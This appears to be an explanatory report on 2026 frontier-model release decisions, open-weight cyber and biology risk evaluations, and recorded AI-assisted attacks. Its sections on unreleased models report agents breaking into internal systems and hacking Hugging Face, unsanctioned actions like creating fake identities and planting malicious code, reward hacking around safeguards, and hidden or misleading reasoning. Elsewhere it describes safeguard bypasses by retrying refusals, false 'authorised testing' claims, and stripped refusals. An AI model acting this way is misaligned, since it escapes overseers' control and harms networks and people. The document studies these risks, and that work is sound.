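Anthropic did something similar two years later with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April 2026, describes the model's safety tests and was the company's first such report on a model it was not making generally available. In tests, Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This skill can help defenders repair programs or attackers break into them. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to organisations that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing, under terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work.

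Anthropic attributed the decision "largely" to hacking, and its assessments of the other dangers were milder:

- For known types of chemical and biological weapons, it considered the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible".
- For new types, it thought the risk would stay low even if anyone could use the model, though it was very uncertain about this.
- For misalignment, it judged the risk very low but higher than with earlier models.

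Anthropic did take one new precaution against misalignment. Before giving its staff an early version of Mythos Preview for general use, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems. The company called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but early versions had occasionally acted recklessly, and a very capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves.

Anthropic also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rules for handling dangerous models, had not required it to withhold this one. The restriction was voluntary, and the company could end it at any time.

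The Electronic Frontier Foundation had rejected the comparison between withholding GPT-2 and responsible disclosure of software flaws. The comparison fits Mythos Preview much better, because its dangers include actual software flaws, which some of the people who received the model could fix.

Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview available to everyone, but it wanted to offer similar models widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. Simon Willison, a programmer who quoted the announcement on his blog, found the security risks credible and thought the delay was a reasonable trade-off. The delay lasted nine weeks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on 9 June the company launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards against hacking and against questions about dangerous biology. A small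 group of defenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted.

In April, Anthropic thought AI hacking skills were too dangerous for public use in any form. By June, it trusted its safeguards to contain the danger on a hosted model, so the risk of hacking had become a reason to keep the weights private while selling access.

In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the critical level and that, despite this, it would soon release the model broadly. Only trusted testers would have access to Astra's most powerful hacking abilities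 at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Between these two cases, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). These limits are little evidence of the labs' own reasons, because the labs did not choose them.

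### Amodei's two concerns

In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and some US officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter defending open weights. Google and OpenAI signed after first abstaining, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Critics accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Late that month, Anthropic published a statement in reply from its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

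His main concern is that authoritarian governments, above all China's, will build more powerful models than the United States has. Those governments could use the models to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. He calls it "irrelevant" whether such models have open weights. He suggests that the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese lab trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security ministry.

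Misuse and misalignment come second. People might use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and the models might have serious alignment problems. For these risks, Amodei thinks open-weight models "potentially present a higher risk than closed models", whichever country they come from. Developers can hardly apply safeguards to them or monitor their use, and cannot withdraw them after release.

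Amodei rejects a ban and writes that Anthropic has never advocated one. Stopping American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would not stop criminals, he argues, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He asks for three other measures:

1. Keep powerful chips and the equipment to make them out of China, and stop smuggling. This mainly addresses his first concern.
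2. Act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. He thinks this can bring Chinese labs to within a few months of American ones.
3. Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. This addresses misuse and misalignment, and he thinks China would have to take part for it to work.

Withholding weights does not stop distillation, which requires only a model's answers, and customers of a closed model get those too. So on Amodei's account, withholding weights does fairly little to reduce the danger he fears most. It matters more for his second concern, but even there he wants to test whether a given open-weight model is riskier rather than assume it is.

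The industry letter claimed that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei suspects the opposite in biology, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case. He presents this as a worry that tests should settle. Supporters of open weights also disagree with him about the value of control. As Axios notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), they see it as a strength that no single company can decide who uses a model.

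### Models that staff doubt they can release

Labs leave many models unreleased for ordinary reasons, so the existence of a stronger private model is not evidence that the lab considers it too dangerous to release. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using a "Model 2", which was noticeably better than its released models at many internal tasks, and that it had no plans to release it. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

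By then, though, misalignment had become a practical problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that during testing, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got into the company's internal systems and hacked Hugging Face. It also reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project. Mythos 5 took most of these actions.

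On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had become hard or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

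Mills describes two technical problems. The first comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests. More capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by getting around safeguards. The second involves the reasoning that many models write before they answer, which researchers check for signs of trouble. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version.

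The sources are anonymous and include people outside the two companies, so the report cannot show what share of the staff agrees with them. But their worry fits executives' public statements. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

These concerns apply to any access, even through a closely monitored service. One proposal, to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built with them, would protect against malicious customers but not against a misaligned model, which can do harm without any customer. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the attack on Hugging Face supports this, since the models that carried it out had never been released.

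## Do open-weight models make cyberattacks easier?

Anthropic gave hacking as its main reason for restricting Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI slowed Astra's release over the same worry. Hacking is also easier to test than most dangerous skills, because researchers can build a practice network, tell a model to break in and see how far it gets.

### How researchers measure hacking ability

The simplest tests check one skill at a time. AISI tracks models over time on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. It grades each task by the experience a person would need to complete it. Eighteen suit somebody with a technical job but little knowledge of security, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten.

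Other tests start from a known flaw and ask the model to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Models can reach a series of milestones, from crashing the software to "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker take over the target. ExploitBench is the main test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

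A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model must carry out a whole attack without human help. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company with about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model begins with access to the network, so the range tests what an intruder could do after getting in.

Cyber ranges can test whether a model can follow a plan for hours, which short tasks cannot. But ranges test several abilities at once, so when a model gets stuck, AISI cannot tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of a long task.

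### The lag in July 2026

In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. It tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, looked for earlier closed models that did about as well, and counted the months between their release dates. Each model had five attempts at every short task and ten at The Last Ones.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
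|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months is the lag of GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. In internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

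The open-weight models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though this helps only if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so actual costs may differ.

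Safeguards hardly affected the results. V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying the task a few times.

AISI said it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its setup to get the best results from them. It used few ranges, and it considers their results weaker evidence than those from the short tasks. The closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched dated from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and in July AISI could not say whether open-weight models would repeat them.

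### Kimi K3 could not finish its exploits

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released their assessment of the model on 23 July. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, better than GLM-5.2's 24%. The leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Kimi K3 did worst at the most dangerous milestone, arbitrary code execution. It never achieved this in 41 tries, while the leading US models did so 20 times on average. Kimi K3 could get part of the way from a flaw to an attack but could not complete the takeover.

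On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models, but one of Kimi K3's ten runs completed every step. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. This is the right way to compare skill, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. For a criminal choosing between an unrestrained Kimi K3 and a restrained American model, the difference in usable ability is smaller than the gap in scores.

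The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company distilling Claude would collect few examples of advanced hacking. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but if it is right, safeguards on a hosted model also make its hacking skills harder to copy.

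### Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, after removing hacking data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On 8 December, AISI reported that the model was about as good at attacking networks as Claude Mythos 5, released in June, and was the first open-weight model to reach that level (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

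AISI used three new ranges with better defences than The Last Ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, describes them in some detail:

- Doing Life is a small company network that follows basic security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside and has to complete 23 steps.
- Doing Life Advanced gives the model no login and no foothold. It starts outside with only a vulnerable website to attack, and the machines behind it have up-to-date software.
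- Zero Energy has no deliberate weakness at all. Security reviewers checked the design and knew of no way in.

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 full attacks in 10 attempts, step 20 on average | 2 in 10, step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 in 10 | 0 in 10, best attempt reached step 21 |
| Zero Energy | 0 in 12 | 0 in 12 |

These numbers do not show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better at hacking. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could have a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and AISI acknowledges that its samples are too small to rule out modest differences either way. AISI also did not test exploit writing, so Kimi K3.1 Pro may still have its predecessor's main weakness.

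AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it to customers. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing, so a malicious user would not have to remove its refusals first. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42. An attacker would also have to pay for failed attempts. If those cost about the same, three successes in ten attempts would cost $140 each.

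Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held. The lag is somewhat longer if counted to November, when people could first download the weights. Epoch AI, a research group, describes Mythos 5 as only modestly better on hacking tests than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Open weights took about seven months from that announcement to reach roughly this level.

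Open-weight models can become more dangerous even if they stay the same length of time behind closed models. Closed models improved sharply in spring 2026, and open-weight models have now made the same jump, while the best closed models have improved again. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

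### Why a range is not a company

Nobody defends the networks in AISI's ranges. A real company may have staff who watch for intruders and security software that cuts off suspicious machines, so an attacker who sets off an alarm can lose all access. On a range, a model can set off any number of alarms without consequence. The ranges also have no cloud services, which many companies rely on, and the builders made sure that a route to the goal existed on every range except Zero Energy. Martin quotes AISI as saying that neither Doing Life range "necessarily shows a model could compromise a well-defended network".

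Zero Energy most closely resembles a well-run company, and Kimi K3.1 Pro failed there every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record should be treated with some caution, because a setup error gave it a head start and it faced no defenders. AISI also notes in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect how the models behave with their safeguards on.

Ranges can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. A model on a range works alone, while a criminal using one can step in when it gets stuck. A criminal can also try hundreds of companies and needs only one with poor security. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems by accident during security tests over the summer. The models did not have to solve anything like Zero Energy, and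 mostly used basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, also worries most about ordinary weaknesses. He said in November that the danger has grown because attackers can now find and exploit long-neglected flaws on a much larger scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". So AISI's results matter most for small organisations with basic protection, and much less for a bank with a security team on duty all night.

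### Recorded attacks

In autumn 2026, two security companies published detailed accounts of attacks that used open-weight models. These accounts probably describe only part of what happened, since no developer can monitor private copies of a model. In both cases researchers could examine the attackers' systems, so the evidence may come mainly from careless attackers.

The larger case involves a group that the American security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes attacks with ARTEX, a freely available program that coordinates several AI agents. The agents ran on DeepSeek and another commercial language model. In the 11 days from 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX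 AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that it broke into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and an interior ministry in the Middle East.

Far fewer than 200 organisations are known to have suffered a break-in. *ARTEX* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed intruder activity after a successful break-in at nine organisations. The headline of *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) gives 140 compromised targets. The lower figure is safer because it counts only the cases where CrowdStrike confirmed this later activity.

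There is good evidence that the attackers used DeepSeek, because CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work from a server the group had left exposed. The link to China is less certain because it depends on CrowdStrike's judgement alone. Bot Mutiny found no confirmation from a government or a victim, and CrowdStrike sells protection against this kind of attack. The role of open weights is even less certain, because DeepSeek also offers its models as a hosted service and the group could have used them without downloading the weights.

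Trent (2026) points out in *ARTEX at Scale* that a person directed Vapor Panda's agents, and that the agents avoided computers with security monitoring. Good monitoring evidently made a machine less attractive, which fits the gap between ranges and defended networks. In one break-in, the agents read about 1.4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) for planning alone. At the price AISI estimated for V4-Pro, that would cost less than $20.

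Vapor Panda has been active since 2021, so it could break into networks before ARTEX existed. Cornelißen reports that the group probably used the agents to get into more places in less time, not to carry out a new kind of mission, so AI seems to have mainly saved this group labour.

The other case is better evidence about downloaded weights. *BOSSAI*, a report the security company Acronis published on 4 November 2026, describes one person in Taiwan who ran 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Acronis confirmed break-ins at universities and emergency services, and the theft of medical data. The operator built the system with commercial hosted models, but those models refused to look for weaknesses or attack anything. Chinese open models with their original safeguards also refused, and some warned the operator about computer crime law.

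After losing the help of safeguarded models, the operator turned to models on his or her own machines whose refusals somebody had removed. Labs that warn about open weights fear this kind of switch, because no company can shut the local models off. But the local models were worse than the safeguarded ones. They ran on too little computing power, made many mistakes and produced more material than one person could handle. They also skipped a Honduran military base because they classified it as outside their task.

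Acronis examined the operator's whole setup, so its account of which models refused is fairly strong evidence. That account cannot show that the break-ins depended on the local models, because the operator also used other hacking tools. Acronis names no affiliation or clear motive for the operator. The operator's limits may be temporary, since the local models were much weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro is likely to be, though a model of that size also needs far more hardware.

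Closed models have helped attackers as well. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He had little skill and gave vague instructions, and Claude did most of the technical work. He told the models he was doing authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The OALABS researchers who investigated him learned all this from files on a computer he had used, as researchers did in the other two cases.

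His experience was almost the opposite of the BOSSAI operator's, whose hosted models refused to help without proof that the work was legal. Safeguards on hosted models evidently stop some attackers but not others, and nobody has counted how many they stop. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) gives more evidence that criminals use hosted products. The security team at Cisco Talos collected logs of requests from attackers' own machines, which ran tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The study covered only cloud-based AI, so it doesn't show how many attackers prefer open weights.

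Uren thinks the man in Addis Ababa could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local machine. This is plausible because open-weight models have improved quickly at AISI's tasks, but it is untested, and the BOSSAI operator's trouble with local models is a reason to doubt it.

### Do defenders need the same tools?

Supporters of open weights answer that defenders can use these models too. A company that finds its own flaws first can fix them before anyone attacks. Uren reports that security researchers are getting better at using open-weight models to find software flaws, even models that trail the frontier. In a speech reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), Horne said that the Linux project, whose software runs a large share of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.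 Nobody has shown how much of this work relied on open-weight models.

Defenders can sometimes use a model without having its weights. Project Glasswing gave some of them a head start with a hosted model, whereas published weights become available to attackers and defenders on the same day.

The case for open weights is stronger for defenders whom a developer will not serve or who cannot share their data. For example, a hospital investigating a break-in may not want to send patient records to an AI company. AISI also considers it a benefit that the developer cannot change or withdraw an open-weight model once people are using it. Filters can also block legitimate work, as they did in Moonshot's coding tests.

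Defenders outside the United States have a further reason to want open weights. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos, and on 8 December Anthropic announced that it would block all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption (Martin reports both). A security researcher in Kenya or Brazil who depends on a hosted model can suddenly lose access to it without having done anything wrong.

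Attackers and defenders with access to the same model can't make equal use of it. Dave Chismon, a senior technology officer at the NCSC, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker has little reason to care if an AI agent breaks something on a stranger's network, but a company that gives an agent the same freedom on its own network may cause the kind of outage it wanted to prevent. Finding a flaw in software also doesn't make anyone safer until its users install the fix, which can take months.

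It isn't yet clear whether attackers or defenders are gaining more. Martin wrote that software makers issued fixes at record rates over the summer, and that by September observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks. In early November officials still hadn't seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws found, but they expected it to. On 24 November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out only that month, so they can't explain much of the rise.

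In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026), a researcher who supports open models, responded to a rush of serious security flaws in October that some people called "Black October". He saw it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But he also wrote that the people who respond to such emergencies were overstretched, and took this as a sign that the system was working. A wave of published flaws is hard to interpret because it means both that defenders are finding problems and that attackers have more flaws to exploit.

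Uren calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on better security instead. His advice on security is sound, but withholding weights still has some value because organisations need time to replace old systems and install patches. AISI's tests suggest that keeping the strongest models closed has given them about four to seven months. The benefit depends on how they use that time, and a company that leaves its known flaws open for a year gains almost nothing.

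## Could open-weight models help someone make a biological weapon?

Researchers can study how attackers have used AI to break into networks, but they have no similar record of AI-assisted biological attacks. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, treats the first major attack as still to come, though it notes that AI developers and government institutes now consider one credible. The evidence therefore has to come from experiments, which use harmless viruses, written plans and exam questions.

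### What a beginner lacks

Someone with no training in biology would face several obstacles:

- A beginner doesn't know which methods exist, what order they go in or what to do when one fails. Much of this is in published papers, and a chat model can find it, explain it simply and answer follow-up questions.
- A beginner has no laboratory skill. Keeping cells alive and free of contamination takes practice, and biologists usually learn it by watching someone else. A model can describe the work and comment on photographs, but the user still has to do it.
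- A beginner has no laboratory, cells, chemicals or DNA. A model can't supply these, though it can give advice on getting them. Companies that make DNA to order check orders for dangerous sequences.

Someone using a model to help make a biological weapon would need to ask it many questions over weeks or months, and some of them would reveal the purpose. The developer of a hosted model might notice and close the account, but nobody else would see the questions if the person ran a private copy.

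Hosted models are also vulnerable. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI says it has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. But bypassing them is getting harder. For questions about biological misuse, AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards and more than 7 hours for another model released six months later. Safeguards on open-weight models have improved much less.

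Open-weight models add much to the risk of biological weapons only if a lack of information is what stops people from making them. If most would-be attackers fail at the laboratory work or can't get the materials, a private copy of a very knowledgeable model won't help them much.

### The laboratory trial

The best test of this is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They gave 76 of them internet access with AI tools blocked, and gave the other 77 internet access plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had safety training and a short course on using language models,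 but nobody taught them biology.

The tasks used a harmless virus to simulate the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

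Too few people finished in either group to conclude that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

Other measures looked somewhat better for AI:

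- In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance.
- The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

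The models helped most with step-by-step procedures. In the DNA task they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong supplies, and beginners could not easily spot the errors. People who used the models more did no better at the cell task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if the hard part is learning manual technique.

The participants used closed models, but with the safety filters off, so their situation was fairly close to that of someone with a private copy. The models, which included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are now out of date. By August 2025, OpenAI had found that a version of its open-weight gpt-oss, fine-tuned for biology, did about as well as o3 on written tests (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025), and anyone can now download a stronger model.

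The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do the steps separately. It was harder in other ways, since a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help.

### Better plans on paper

AI makes a much larger difference to written plans. UK AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for people with a frontier model as for people with only the internet (the plausible range was 2.8 to 7.9). If a fifth of the internet group had succeeded, for example, just over half of the AI group would have. AISI tested some of the procedures in a laboratory to check its scoring.

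In May 2025 Anthropic published results from its own trial of Claude Opus 4. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the model improved people's performance on tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon by a factor of 2.53, and that this led Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards. Opus 4 was also one of the models in the laboratory trial, where the benefit was smaller and might have been zero. The trials are not directly comparable, but they suggest that planning scores overstate what a beginner could do in a laboratory.

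AISI reports that beginners in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more did better. Hong and colleagues found no link between use and performance. The link AISI reports may only mean that determined people both ask more questions and work harder.

The most recent trial compared two open-weight models, Beam and Kimi K3. Reflection AI, an American company, published it in November 2026 as part of the safety tests of Beam, its first open-weight model (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The company gave 20 people without a science background five hours to plan how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists first reconstructed in 2005. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans against a list of 14 elements.

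People using Kimi K3 averaged 6.6 points and those using Beam averaged 0.4, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers material help to beginners.

That conclusion is too strong for this trial. It had no group without AI, so it could not measure how much either model helped. An average is also a poor guide to the risk from a rare person who does unusually well. One in ten Kimi K3 users made real progress in an afternoon, but the trial cannot show whether this was due to the model or their own ability. Beam also refuses dangerous requests far more often than Kimi K3, which may explain some of its lower score, and a malicious user could train the refusals away.

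All these trials tested beginners. Hong and colleagues suspect that trained biologists get more out of a model because they ask better questions and notice its mistakes. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A state program already has laboratories and staff, so it faces few of the obstacles that held back the students.

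### Written tests and computer tasks

Open-weight models now beat experts on difficult biology questions. Reflection AI ran 13 open-weight models on four tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. On three of the tests, a model got credit only if it picked every correct statement in a list and no wrong ones.

| Test | What it covers | Human experts | Kimi K3 | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
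| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | Below 33% | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | Below 14% | 47.9% | 37.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | Practical work with viruses | 21.1% | 50.5% | 52% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with pathogens of concern | Below 31% | 60% | 61% |

The human figures are averages or medians, and on some tests the experts answered only questions in their own field, but the models' lead is too large for these facts to explain. On the last test, even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3%. Closed models may still have some advantage, but open-weight models no longer lack expert-level written knowledge.

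AI companies rely heavily on such tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found that automatically graded questions made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These questions are cheap to run and their results are easy to compare, but experts wrote them in technical language, and a beginner may not know what to ask. In the laboratory trial, students with models did little better than those without them, even though the models scored very well.

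Most open-weight models also answer dangerous questions without tampering. Reflection AI gave 13 models the same 398 high-risk biology requests. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. None of the other ten refused more than 35.9%. The test did not measure whether the answers were correct or useful.

Models can do some of the computer work too. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three tasks: designing pieces of DNA that fit together, disguising a sequence to get past the checks that DNA companies run, and programming a laboratory robot. The agents beat the median expert on all three. They were weakest at the disguise task, for which no published method exists. When Reflection AI later ran the test, the best open-weight model earned less than half the available points on that task. Nobody ordered any DNA, so the test does not show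 that a disguised sequence would get past a real company's checks.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused the disguise task every time. The open-weight models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 rarely refused any task, and the same was true of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is closed. Keeping the weights private lets a developer block such work but doesn't ensure that it will.

In three laboratory runs, a robot assembled harmless DNA using code written by OpenAI's o4-mini, while a person set up the equipment and passed error messages back to the model. If such robots become common, beginners' lack of hands-on laboratory skill will be less of a barrier to making a biological weapon than it was in 2025.

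### The 2023 warning

The best-known biological argument against publishing weights, which predates these results, comes from Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023). In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access...*, they asked 17 people to find out how to obtain the 1918 virus while openly pretending to be terrorists. The participants questioned both the original version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and a "Spicy" version without safeguards.

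The original refused almost every openly malicious request, and the Spicy version nearly always tried to help. Removing the safeguards had cost about $200. Nobody got all the necessary information in the one to three hours allowed, though one person came close.

The experiment had no group that used only the internet, so it could not show how much more Llama 2 helped than a search engine would have. Some participants were graduate students in synthetic biology. Gopal and colleagues replied that they never claimed the information was unavailable elsewhere. They argued that a model makes the information easier to understand and so makes a project look feasible. They cited an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers already have the skills to assemble an influenza virus, and feared that models would enable people without those skills to do so too.

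Three years later, some of Gopal and colleagues' predictions have held up well. Users can still remove safeguards cheaply, and models know far more and make fewer mistakes. But Gopal and colleagues also inferred that because a model can explain the process, many more people could carry it out. The laboratory trial gives reason to doubt that inference, at least for the models of 2025.

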